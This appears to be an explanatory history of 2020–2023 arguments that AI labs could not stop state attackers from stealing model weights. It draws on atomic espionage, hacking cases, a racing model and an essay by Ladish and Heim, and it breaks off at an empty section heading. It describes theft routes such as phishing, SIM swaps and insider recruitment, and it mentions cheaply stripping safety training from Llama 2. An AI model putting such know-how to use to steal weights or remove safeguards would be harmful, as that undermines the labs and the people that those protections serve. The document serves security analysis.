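# Warnings that AI labs could not protect their models from state attackers, 2020 to 2023

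## Model weights, state attackers and AI labs around 2020

Between 2020 and 2023, a small group of writers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence argued that the leading AI companies could not stop a capable state from stealing their models. Their chief concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. If a cautious company built such a system and spent months testing it before use, the testing would not restrain a less cautious government that had already copied it. A theft could also intensify the race between developers and leave each less time for safety work. The writers therefore wanted more people to work in information security, which protects information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, change or destruction.

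### What a thief would copy

The AI models discussed here have two parts, an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture determines which arithmetic operations the model performs on its input and in what order. The weights are the numbers used in those operations. They start out roughly random, and training gradually adjusts them using an enormous quantity of text or other data until the model predicts well. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

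Stealing a model's weights is more like stealing a finished jet engine than stealing its blueprints. Someone with the blueprints still has to build a factory, master the alloys and test the result for years. Unlike an engine, weights can also be copied, which takes only disk space. According to RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, a rival trying to reproduce the weights needs the computing power, the training data and the unpublished improvements in method that went into them. Outside estimates put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 78 million dollars and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly 200 million. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

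By 2020, training a large language model already cost far more than running it. In May of that year, Brown, Mann and colleagues presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model, built by the San Francisco lab OpenAI, had 175 billion weights, ten times more than any comparable model before it. Training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years of work for a machine performing $10^{15}$ operations every second. The team discovered a bug in the filter that should have kept test questions out of the training data, but they could not afford to train the model again and presented it with the flaw. Generating a hundred pages of output with the finished model took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth a few cents.

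Brown and colleagues also published their accounting of the computation, which allows a direct comparison. Producing one token takes about 2 operations per weight. Training took about 6 operations per weight for each token of text, and the model trained on 300 billion tokens. With $N$ weights, the amount of output that uses as much computation as the training did is

$$\frac{6N \times 300\ \text{billion}}{2N} = 900\ \text{billion tokens},$$

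or something like 675 billion words. A thief with a copy of GPT-3 would have had to generate that much text before spending as much computation on it as OpenAI had.

Copying the file is quick. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in half precision, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights occupy

$$175 \times 10^{9} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 350\ \text{GB}.$$

By 2020, many offices had internet connections of 1 gigabit per second, which could transfer the whole 350 GB model in about 47 minutes. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take just under eight hours.

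*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, calls for organisations to cap the outbound connection in hardware, so that copying a model takes too long to be worth attempting even if nobody notices. At 1 megabit per second, copying GPT-3's 350 GB would take 32 days. According to the standard, the cap works only while the model is much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave the building, so growth in model size helps defenders. RAND put the frontier models of 2024 in the terabytes and expected them to keep growing, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to spot.

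The figure of 47 minutes also covers only the last step of a theft, after the attacker has reached the machine that holds the weights and can read the file. Getting that far is most of the work. RAND listed 38 methods that could help, in nine groups that range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and many of them would only move the attacker one step closer. A stream of 350 GB leaving a network is also conspicuous if anyone is watching, and an attacker who slowed it down to hide it would need longer than 47 minutes.

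Finally, a thief would have to run the stolen model. Brown and colleagues called models of this size "expensive and inconvenient" to run. They split GPT-3 across many processors during training, and for some public benchmarks the model was too large to fit on the test server. A government or a large company could have found the hardware in 2020, but a lone hacker would have had trouble. The architecture would have been no obstacle, because OpenAI had published it while keeping the weights private. The paper gives the number of layers and their width, the learning rate and the mix of training texts.

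### Criminals, insiders and states

How hard it is to steal from a lab depends on the attacker, and attackers differ mostly in how much they can spend and how long they can wait.

Criminals need to make a profit, so they favour methods that work cheaply on many victims, and they can move on when one victim proves difficult. Phishing, the use of fake messages to extract passwords or plant software, is popular for that reason, though Brown and colleagues noted that it is popular with every class of attacker. A lab that keeps its software up to date and guards its passwords well is at least a less attractive target than one that does not.

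Unlike outside criminals, insiders who steal or leak already have legitimate access. An engineer who is allowed to read the weights does not need to break in, and may need little money or skill. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed on many points but reached a consensus that insiders were a significant source of risk. Some insiders act for an outside organisation, which can acquire them through methods on RAND's list such as bribes, extortion and placing a candidate in a company's hiring process.

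States are best placed to do so. A state attacker is an intelligence service, or a group working for one, with money, time and legal cover that criminals lack. The security trade calls such groups advanced persistent threats, or APTs. An intelligence service that wants one company's secrets can keep trying for years, and can assign a team to build tools for that company alone. It can also stockpile zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed. RAND collected some indications of the scale of state cyber operations. American spy agencies carried out 231 in 2011, according to a *Washington Post* report. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least 3.7 billion dollars for cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea allegedly spends between 400 and 800 million. These totals cover operations for every purpose, and do not show how much effort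 any state would devote to an AI lab.

RAND also asked its experts which attackers could carry out which methods against an average technology company. By their estimates, eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for all but the two most capable classes of attacker, and feasible for at least one of those two. Good protection against criminals therefore leaves gaps against states. But the experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about the strong ones, whose best operations are rare and secret. The evidence is thus weakest for the attackers the warnings were about, and the warnings from 2020 were written before even RAND's rough scores were available.

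OpenAI had its own, simpler scheme. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted the people who might abuse GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, into three tiers: the unskilled, those with moderate programming ability, and APTs. They wrote that OpenAI "cannot devote significant resources to fighting APT actors" and considered governments and specialised firms better equipped to do so. The remark concerns propaganda and spam that someone might write with GPT-2, not the security of OpenAI's own servers, but it gives a sense of how a lab of OpenAI's size regarded state-level opponents.

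Solaiman and colleagues knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2. For the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in APT operations since GPT-2 appeared and thought language models might not yet merit a large investment from such groups. These analysts, too, were assessing misuse of the models' output rather than theft, but a state that sees little use for a technology has little reason to steal it. Warnings of state theft in 2020 were therefore predictions about more capable models.

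### The labs in 2020

Around 2020, the companies that trained the most capable models, now usually called frontier labs, were primarily research groups. DeepMind, in London, belonged to Google's parent company. OpenAI, founded in 2015, had a nonprofit and a for-profit arm, and launched its first commercial product on 11 June 2020 (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*). The GPT-3 paper listed 31 authors. Labs had to learn to keep their work secret, because researchers in the field made their names by publishing and commonly released code and trained models with their papers so that others could check and extend the work.

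OpenAI also did not own all the machines it depended on. It trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, and in May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer built "exclusively for OpenAI" (quoted by the technology blog TechTalks). Renting from a large cloud company may well have made OpenAI safer on balance, since a large company can afford security staff that a young lab cannot. But it also enlarged the attack surface, meaning the hardware, software and people through which someone can attack a system. An intruder could now get in through Microsoft or through one of Microsoft's own suppliers (a supply-chain attack).

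GPT-2 was the first deliberate departure from open publication. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November. In the meantime, selected research partners could use the larger versions under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Solaiman and colleagues reported minimal evidence of misuse by the end of the staged release.

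Solaiman and colleagues also reported that withholding GPT-2 had not kept it scarce. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated the model but, after talking to other researchers, decided against publishing his version. A group at Brown University also replicated it and did publish, partly to prove that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that obscurity could no longer protect a model that OpenAI had already described in public. Stealing a model of that size would therefore have saved a rival rather little. Theft of GPT-3 would have saved more, because the model took far more compute to rebuild. Brown and colleagues put the training of the largest GPT-2 in the tens of petaflop/s-days and that of GPT-3 in the thousands, a hundredfold increase that put replication well beyond most students.

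OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3. From June 2020 it sold access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send text to the model and receive its reply while the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's reasons, according to its announcement, included the need for revenue and control over how the model was used. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, it wrote that an API "feels inherently safer" because the company can cut off a harmful user, whereas nobody can recall a published model. Policy researchers later called this kind of arrangement structured access. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API, and it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

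RAND saw no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone may download. OpenAI kept GPT-3 back, so it had weights to protect. It could not keep them offline, because paying customers expected to use the model at any hour, and the machines holding the weights had to stay reachable from the internet. RAND later named this need for constant availability as a serious constraint on how far a company can isolate its models. The API kept the public from downloading GPT-3, but it remained unclear how well OpenAI, and the companies it relied on, could defend the servers behind it.

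### The writers and where they published

The people who took up that question published mostly on two websites. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, part of which prioritizes preventing global catastrophes. LessWrong is an older site devoted to reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Posts on both sites appear without formal peer review, but readers criticize them in the comments, sometimes including people who work in security. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded work on catastrophic risks, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group with roots in Oxford, also recur in this history.

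The people giving these warnings formed a close community with ties to the labs they worried about. Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote the community's best-known essay on the subject with Lennart Heim, worked on the security team at Anthropic, a lab that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Heim worked at GovAI. They thanked Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and Ben Mann, second author of the GPT-3 paper, among others, for comments. Such people knew from the inside how labs worked, but they also shared many assumptions about AGI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

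Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), who both worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that leading AI projects would probably face increasingly sophisticated attacks from states and others. They suggested that some readers train in security. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a security expert since February 2018 without success, and Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated existing demand at roughly 3 to 15 people. Three years later, Ladish and Heim presented their essay *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* as a follow-up to that post.

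## Past espionage and hacking cases used as evidence, 2020 to 2022

Ladish and Heim argued that spies and hackers had taken secrets from governments and companies with more to lose and stronger defences than an AI lab, so a lab facing the same attackers should expect to lose its secrets too. They called these cases "reference class failures", a reference class being a group of similar cases used to estimate how likely something is. One of their examples was the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. They cited no case in which a state had stolen a model from an AI lab.

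An argument from past cases depends on how closely they resemble an attack on an AI lab, and on whether the breaches that became public are typical of what happens when a capable attacker picks a target.

### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

A writer using the initials GAA posted a study devoted to the atomic case, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. The study draws on decrypted Soviet cables, notes on the KGB's archives and the standard histories.

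Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. The pages covered methods of separating uranium isotopes, designs for the Oak Ridge plant and the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Alan Nunn May supplied 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and reported on a Canadian reactor.

The bomb design was among the most valuable items. An atomic bomb needs a critical mass, enough fissile material to start a chain reaction, and must hold that mass together until much of it has reacted. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium-235 into another. The Nagasaki bomb used conventional explosives to squeeze a core of plutonium. Critical mass falls with the square of the density, so plutonium squeezed to twice its density needs a quarter of the mass.

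This second design, called implosion, suited the Soviet Union particularly well. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore, and extracting enough uranium-235 from the poorer Soviet ore would have been slow and expensive. That ore was good enough for breeding plutonium, but a plutonium bomb works only by implosion. By stealing the design, the Soviet Union got round a Western control on materials. GAA suggested that controls on AI chips and information might depend on each other in the same way.

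Two spies separately gave Moscow the implosion design. The programme's leaders had reason to believe they would be killed if a test failed, and the second copy gave them some assurance that the FBI had not planted the first.

The American government itself revealed a good deal about its atomic bomb project in the Smyth Report, an official account released on 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of newly drafted engineers, and the spies' material filled some of the gaps. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had wanted above all to protect the most advanced technical secrets. His critics said that a general outline saves a follower time, and the historian Michael Gordin thought they were closer to the truth. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave this kind of general outline.

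Most of the spies acted from ideology. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and German Communist who had fled to England from the Nazis, offered his knowledge to a party contact before he reached America. Ted Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He wanted to prevent anyone from blackmailing the Soviet Union at a future peace conference. The KGB liked to pay even its volunteers, because someone who has taken money finds it harder to stop or confess. According to GAA, money otherwise played a small part, probably because the penalties included decades in prison or death, which few people will risk for a fee.

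The Manhattan Project's security staff missed the spies partly because, as Groves later told a congressional hearing, they had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. Groves feared that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget and cut it off. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared responsibility for catching spies. Many of the best scientists also sympathised with the Soviet Union, and the project was in too much of a hurry to do without them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, written for managers of nuclear security, warns against similar failings, such as putting production ahead of security and having subunits that do not share information.

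Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees, though senior staff were overrepresented among them. British and American intelligence identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables, and he confessed. Hall did not confess, and the American government let him go because a trial would have exposed its access to those cables. The public learned about him in 1995.

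It is harder to say how much this helped the Soviet Union. It tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimated that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which puts the gain at two to three years. GAA accepted the figure as plausible but described it as a subjective guess. Gordin doubted that the spies had saved any time at all, because Soviet scientists checked the material so laboriously, though he granted that the spies had greatly reduced uncertainty. GAA replied that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

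GAA also argued that certainty alone could have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, in part because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. Without espionage, the Korean War might have come later or not at all. This is the study's most speculative step, because other things had also changed by 1950, including the Communist victory in China. The gain of two or three years has better support, and it is enough for GAA's general point that even a short gain is strategically important when a technology is sufficiently powerful.

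### From bomb designs to model weights

GAA's first lesson for AI is that the value of spying depends on the scaling hypothesis, which holds that known techniques are enough to produce transformative AI if developers make the neural networks large enough. If the hypothesis is true, the leader's advantage lies mostly in hardware and the willingness to pay for it, so a spy who steals ideas about algorithms gains little. If it is false, progress may depend on a few insights that a spy could convey in a few pages, and spying would matter a great deal.

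GAA recognised cases in between, in which engineering detail could be worth stealing even if the scaling hypothesis is correct. It quoted Gwern Branwen, a prominent advocate of the hypothesis, who warned people copying someone else's scaled-up system to "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes". Tacit knowledge, such as what researchers call "taste", is harder to steal because there is no document to copy. Taste is a sense for which problems are worth pursuing, and students pick it up by working beside someone who has it.

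All of this concerns knowledge of how to build a model. The conclusion changes when the thief takes a finished model and avoids the cost of training. If the scaling hypothesis is true, that cost is most of the leader's advantage, which makes stolen ideas less valuable and stolen weights more valuable. The weights also reflect the developers' taste in data and methods, so a thief gets some of the benefit of that taste without acquiring it. But the thief does not gain the ability to train the next model. That ability depends on algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, which resemble the bomb design much more closely than weights do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes the security of algorithmic secrets as probably more neglected than that of weights. It still lists the Manhattan Project's information security methods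 among the precedents to study.

The motives would probably differ as well. Most AI research takes place in private companies, where a spy might expect dismissal or a lawsuit instead of prison, so GAA expected money to matter more than it had at Los Alamos. Nationalism could also motivate spies, as could the belief, common among programmers, that software should be free for everyone. In the comments on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, GAA also cited A. Q. Khan, who worked in the Dutch civilian nuclear industry and took what he learned there to Pakistan's weapons programme. Security was lax because the Netherlands had no nuclear weapons and cared little about nuclear secrecy. An AI lab that sees itself as a software business could make the same mistake. A reader pointed out that governments can also recruit spies through blackmail and threats, which companies would find harder to get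 away with, and that governments could use these methods against a company's staff.

### A model of races and theft

GAA believed that theft would make AI more dangerous for everyone, whichever side gained from it. The argument relies on *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The probability that the winning team's AI is safe equals that team's level of care, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ the team does not mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

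Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader takes care $s$, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own care to just below $s-\Delta$. Its expected payoff is then about $s-\Delta$. If it accepts second place, it can expect $s(1-e)$. Overtaking is the better choice when

$$s-\Delta > s(1-e), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

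To stay in front, the leader must therefore keep its care at or below $\Delta/e$. A smaller lead or greater enmity lowers that limit, so a theft can raise the risk twice, first by shrinking the lead and then, if it is discovered, by increasing enmity. In a made-up case with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can keep a care level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If a theft halves the lead, care falls to 0.25. If the discovery of the theft then raises enmity to 1, care falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster reaches 80 per cent.

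There is some historical support for the effect on enmity. The discovery of Nunn May's spying in 1946 may have made governments less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body. Zabel and Muehlhauser had already suggested a simpler way that fear of theft could reduce care, in a footnote to their 2019 post. They wrote that even a project with a comfortable lead will be more willing to spend time on safety checks if its leaders are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime.

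One reader of GAA's study objected that a lead encourages care only if the leader knows about it. With perfect secrecy and no spies, each side would have to assume that the other was close behind. GAA answered that a project can hide its techniques while its general level of capability remains public. The reader asked how anyone would make such disclosures honest and credible. The reader also distrusted the whole approach because the model omits options that real competitors have, such as sabotage, sanctions or war, and a single omission can overturn the result. GAA found this interesting but did not claim to have an answer.

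A second model, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, was forthcoming at the time of GAA and appeared in 2022. It also finds that enmity always raises the risk. But if enmity is high and one side is far behind, that side may see recklessness as its only chance of winning, and a theft that narrows the gap could make it more careful. GAA concludes that the added enmity would outweigh this benefit but estimates neither effect. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, cites the same model on the particular dangers of closely matched competitors. The two accounts are compatible, since GAA describes an exception under certain conditions, but they leave the effect of a narrower gap uncertain. GAA's conclusion depends more on enmity than on the size of the lead.

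Measures to prevent theft can also cause harm. GAA drew on the historian Alex Wellerstein's finding that secrecy rules tend to outlast their purpose. Secrecy could keep outside researchers from noticing that an AI system does not share its makers' goals, or keep safety concerns from reaching everyone who needs to hear them. Background checks could send talented people to less careful competitors. During the Cold War, the United States deported the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

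These drawbacks apply more to secrecy about research than to protecting weights. A lab can keep a model's weights secure and still publish what it has learned about the model's faults, much as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

According to Hatz, Toby Ord drew a different practical lesson from the atomic spies. Ord argued that key ideas would leak even from a project guarded as closely as Los Alamos, so rivals would be close behind and there would be little time for research on safety and control. He concluded that developers should not postpone that research until just before they build powerful AI.

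### Drone makers, phones, Twitter and Nvidia

The more recent cases involved computers. Ladish and Heim referred their readers to Luke Muehlhauser's list of high-stakes security breaches. They quoted its entry on drones, according to which Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs.

The hackers sent spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to a particular recipient, with malicious files attached. Motherboard, a technology news site, listed some of the file names, including "dodd-frank-conflict-minerals.doc" and "April Is the Cruelest Month.pdf". FireEye, the American security company that monitored the campaign, traced it to a group in Shanghai with links to China's military. *Chinese Hackers Seek Drone Secrets* (Schwartz, 2013) quotes a FireEye researcher who said the targets covered unmanned vehicles for land, air and sea, from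 research to manufacturing.

The figure of more than 100 companies is doubtful. Motherboard reported that 123 of the 261 attacks FireEye uncovered were aimed at American drone companies, and hackers can attack one company many times. Wong (2013) gave the number of foreign defence contractors as "at least 20" in the *New York Times* article *Hacking U.S. Secrets, China Pushes for Drones*. Muehlhauser's entry may have counted attacks as companies. The extent of the loss is also uncertain, since FireEye's threat intelligence manager said only that he believed the attack was "largely successful". Paganini (2013) noted in *Chinese hackers increasingly attracted to the drone technology* that it is difficult to show that the Chinese army directs such operations.

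Even with the smaller number, this case comes closest to what the writers feared for AI. A group with apparent state backing spent almost two years targeting one strategically important technology, at small firms as well as large contractors. It got in through email, which every AI lab uses.

Chinese hackers breached the F-35 fighter programme in 2007 and stole data on the aircraft, according to the *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), a list kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. This case fits the claim about stronger defences better, because the victim was the Pentagon.

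Ladish and Heim's examples ran from the technically sophisticated to the very simple. Pegasus, spyware that the company NSO Group sold to governments, was at the sophisticated end. One version could take over an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything, then let the operator read messages and files and listen in. Governments used Pegasus against human rights activists, and Ladish and Heim noted its connection to the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Governments paid millions of dollars for the spyware but did not need to develop it themselves.

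Although the weights of a large model are not stored on phones, a state could use Pegasus on a lab engineer's phone to read messages, learn who has access to what, and capture the engineer's login codes. Good security on the lab's own servers would not prevent this.

The 2020 Twitter hack required far less skill. The hackers manipulated a small number of employees into giving up their credentials, used these to reach Twitter's internal tools, and took over the accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and other prominent people. Ladish and Heim thought teenagers had probably done it. AI labs also have internal tools, and some of their staff have accounts that can read the weights. If an attacker can get into such an account by deceiving one employee, strong encryption elsewhere does little to protect the weights.

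In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, which designs many of the chips used to train AI models, and leaked some of its intellectual property. This attack, too, probably relied on deceiving people. At the time, the group often targeted employees' personal accounts to get past their companies' two-factor authentication. Early signs again suggested that the hackers were teenagers. The stolen information could help a competitor design better AI chips without anyone breaching an AI lab, so Ladish and Heim wanted suppliers to improve their security as well.

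### Arguing from known breaches

If teenagers could get into Twitter and Nvidia, an intelligence service presumably could too. But the two cases do not show that states wanted anything those companies had, or that good defences fail against state attackers. Ladish and Heim said that good security practices could have stopped these attacks or made them much more expensive. The cases are stronger evidence for better passwords and staff training than for the claim that a lab cannot keep out a state.

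A more general problem with the lists of breaches is that their compilers chose what to include. CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* opens with the admission that "Significance is in the eye of the beholder" and concentrates on government agencies, defence and technology companies, and large financial losses. CSIS's survey of Chinese espionage leaves out more than 1,200 lawsuits over stolen intellectual property. These choices are reasonable for a catalogue, but they make it impossible to calculate how often attacks succeed. Twenty breaches would mean a success rate of 80 per cent if attackers had tried 25 targets, but 1 per cent if they had tried 2,000.

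Successful defences rarely make the news, but the Nautilus Institute's *Security at Extreme Scales* describes one at Google. Its author knew of almost no data lost in recent years through attacks on the company's infrastructure, not counting attacks that tricked users into giving up their passwords. The author called this remarkable for such a complex system and attributed it partly to luck. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to insider threats similarly grants that serious insider cases are relatively rare, but defends studying failures in order to learn from them.

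The sample also leaves out thefts that nobody discovered or disclosed. Hall's espionage was not publicly known for half a century. Laws that require companies to report breaches generally cover personal information, so a company whose design is stolen may have no duty to tell anyone. Since successful defences and thefts can both remain hidden, the published cases could make attackers look either stronger or weaker than they are.

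The drone campaign took place near the peak of Chinese state hacking, which McClatchy's *China ramps up hacking of US high-tech companies* (2018) placed in 2013. A rate of attack from those years may not have applied in 2020.

The Manhattan Project may not have been better defended against spies than an AI lab. It had guards, censors and the power of a wartime government, but it directed much of its effort at keeping secrets from Congress and the Axis powers. Its workforce was also vast. At its rate of fewer than one spy per thousand employees, a lab of 500 people would have less than half a spy on average. A small lab can get to know its staff, although each of them may see a larger share of its secrets. But private labs had nothing like the government's security clearances, and GAA's study gives no reason to think that AI would attract spies at the same rate.

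Finally, the atomic spies and the drone hackers took documents, which are much smaller than a large model's weights. At roughly 3,000 characters a page, 10,000 pages of text would fill about 30 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's 350 gigabytes. The ease with which spies removed documents is therefore weak evidence that someone could remove weights unnoticed. But documents are also much harder to use. Soviet scientists had to check what they received, build reactors and factories, and produce the plutonium, and Holloway credited their success to how advanced they already were. A thief with a model's weights and suitable hardware could find out within hours whether the copy worked.

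## The May 2022 essay by Ladish and Heim

Ladish and Heim posted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 May 2022, using spying and hacking cases from earlier decades to support one step of a longer argument. Much of the argument was already familiar on the forum. Zabel and Muehlhauser had written in 2019 that theft would make a malicious or incautious group more likely to be the first to use AGI, and would make races between developers hastier. They called this a common view among people who had studied AGI strategy for several years, though those people disagreed about the details and the size of each risk. Ladish had given feedback on that post. He and Heim added an explanation of why a lab is hard to defend, a longer list of likely targets and some advice.

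Ladish and Heim stated at the top of the essay that they were writing for themselves and not for their employers, Anthropic and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ladish had been a security engineer at Concur Technologies, led security at the cryptocurrency company Reserve and run his own consultancy. Heim had studied computer engineering and worked as a research assistant on the security of networked systems, but had never held a full-time security job.

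### The argument step by step

Ladish and Heim did not number their premises. In order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI could cause human extinction, so its developers need to be extremely cautious. Ladish and Heim assumed this. They wrote that experts tend to agree on the need for caution, but did not cite any.
2. Developers will compete hard, and states will take a strong interest. They asserted the first half and gave three reasons for the second.
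3. States will hack the organisations that build AGI, and the suppliers of those organisations. The same three reasons support this step, along with the hacking of American drone companies.
4. Ordinary security will not keep a state out. They supported this step best, with an account of how many ways there are into a lab and with the past breaches.
5. Theft will put AGI into the hands of less cautious people and increase the pressure on every developer to hurry. They assumed nearly all of this.
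6. Safe paths to AGI therefore need "extraordinary" effort in information security.

Ladish and Heim thought that AGI, unlike other dangerous technologies, could also bring about a stable future in which the risk of extinction is permanently low. If that is right, the first developer to succeed may determine everyone's future, and a government that believed this would have a strong motive to steal the technology.

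The fifth step needed more support than they gave it, because a thief could in principle be as careful as the victim. Two years later, in a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), Ladish argued that a government that steals a model is probably under pressure and in a hurry, and is unlikely to carry out the victim's slow safety plan. He also pointed out that safety training does not protect a stolen model. His research group had removed that training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. This second point is stronger because it does not depend on guessing a thief's character, though it does not show that a thief would want to remove the safeguards.

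The essay's conclusion is also stronger than its premises support. If theft makes disaster more likely, then better security makes it less likely. This supports the statement in Ladish and Heim's summary that limiting what advanced attackers can do "could reduce existential risk". But they later wrote that safe paths "will require" extraordinary effort, which would follow only if nothing else, such as an agreement between governments, could stop a careless state from using what it had stolen.

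They also claimed that current measures were insufficient, but they didn't describe the measures at any lab, so readers had to take the claim on trust. Ladish could hardly have published the weaknesses of his own employer's defences. In his 2024 talk, he said that when he and Heim wrote the essay, Anthropic's security team consisted of himself and Ben Mann, both part-time, and he remembered thinking "we are so not on track for this". His account supports the claim only for Anthropic in 2022. DeepMind, as part of Google's parent company, may have been in a very different position.

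### Why a lab is hard to defend

Ladish and Heim began their case for the fourth step with the attack surface. Using GPT-3 as their example, they asked how many components a system has, how complex each one is and how easily someone could attack it.

Ladish and Heim listed the places where an attacker could start and try to work towards a model's weights. They began with the developers. The GPT-3 paper lists 31 authors, and each developer has a laptop and needs some access to the models. The code usually runs on a cloud provider's machines, which have many components of their own. Other systems collect and clean the training data, and others train and test the model. An attacker could also start with the API, which is open to outside customers.

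The author list is only a rough guide to who could access GPT-3's weights. Some of the 31 authors may have had no access, and one, Jared Kaplan, also belonged to Johns Hopkins University, according to Brown and colleagues. System administrators at OpenAI or Microsoft may have had access without being authors.

A simple calculation, which Ladish and Heim did not make, shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that an attacker has a probability $p$ of compromising any one person in a year, that the attempts are independent, and that one success is enough. With $n$ people, the probability of at least one success is

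$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 5\%$ and $n = 31$, this comes to about 80 per cent. If only three people can read the weights, it falls to about 14 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real attempts are not independent, because a lab that catches one will warn its other employees. But the comparison suggests that restricting access can help a lab a great deal, even if it cannot make any single employee harder to fool.

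Software is a separate problem because labs rely on more code than they can check themselves. Ladish and Heim noted that the Linux kernel alone has more than 20 million lines of code. Linux runs on most cloud servers, and its kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the memory and which program may read which file. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let an intruder get around the restrictions on everything else.

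The essay's figure for the size of the Linux kernel was out of date and low. According to Leemhuis, in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, the kernel passed 20 million lines in mid-2015 and took just under ten years to double. If it grew at a steady rate, it had about 34 million lines when the essay appeared. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* gives a more recent count, which is more than twice the essay's figure.

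However, the total of 20 million lines exaggerates how much code an attacker can use on any one machine. More than half of the code consists of drivers for particular kinds of device, and a computer normally runs only the drivers for the devices it has. The largest component in version 7.2, at nearly 6.4 million lines, operates AMD's graphics chips, so a server with Nvidia chips does not need it. A lab can also remove other parts of the kernel that it does not need. The argument still holds, because a great deal of code remains.

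Ladish and Heim gave other examples of how the software a lab uses could compromise its security. A developer might install a browser plugin that secretly copies source code. Antivirus software, which has to read every file, could send some of them elsewhere. An attacker might find a flaw in the cloud provider's systems, or the lab might misconfigure its own part of the cloud.

Ladish and Heim considered people the weakest part of any computing system. An attacker can send a developer a fake login page, or persuade a help desk to reset the password on an important account. In a SIM swap, the attacker gets a phone company to transfer the victim's number to another SIM card, then receives the login codes that the victim's employer sends by text message. Security specialists call such deceptions social engineering. A single mistake can be enough to let an attacker in. 80,000 Hours, which gives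 career advice to people who want to do good, wrote that a typo might have caused the hack of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign.

Ladish and Heim concluded that modern AI systems are "fundamentally difficult to secure". They thought keeping out ordinary criminals was difficult but not extraordinarily so, while keeping out a state was extremely difficult. Both have the same attack surface to work with, but a state can go on to try the browser plugins, the cloud provider and the help desk after a criminal would have given up. The essay describes many possible ways in, but it does not show how often any of them leads to the weights.

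### Why states would target a lab

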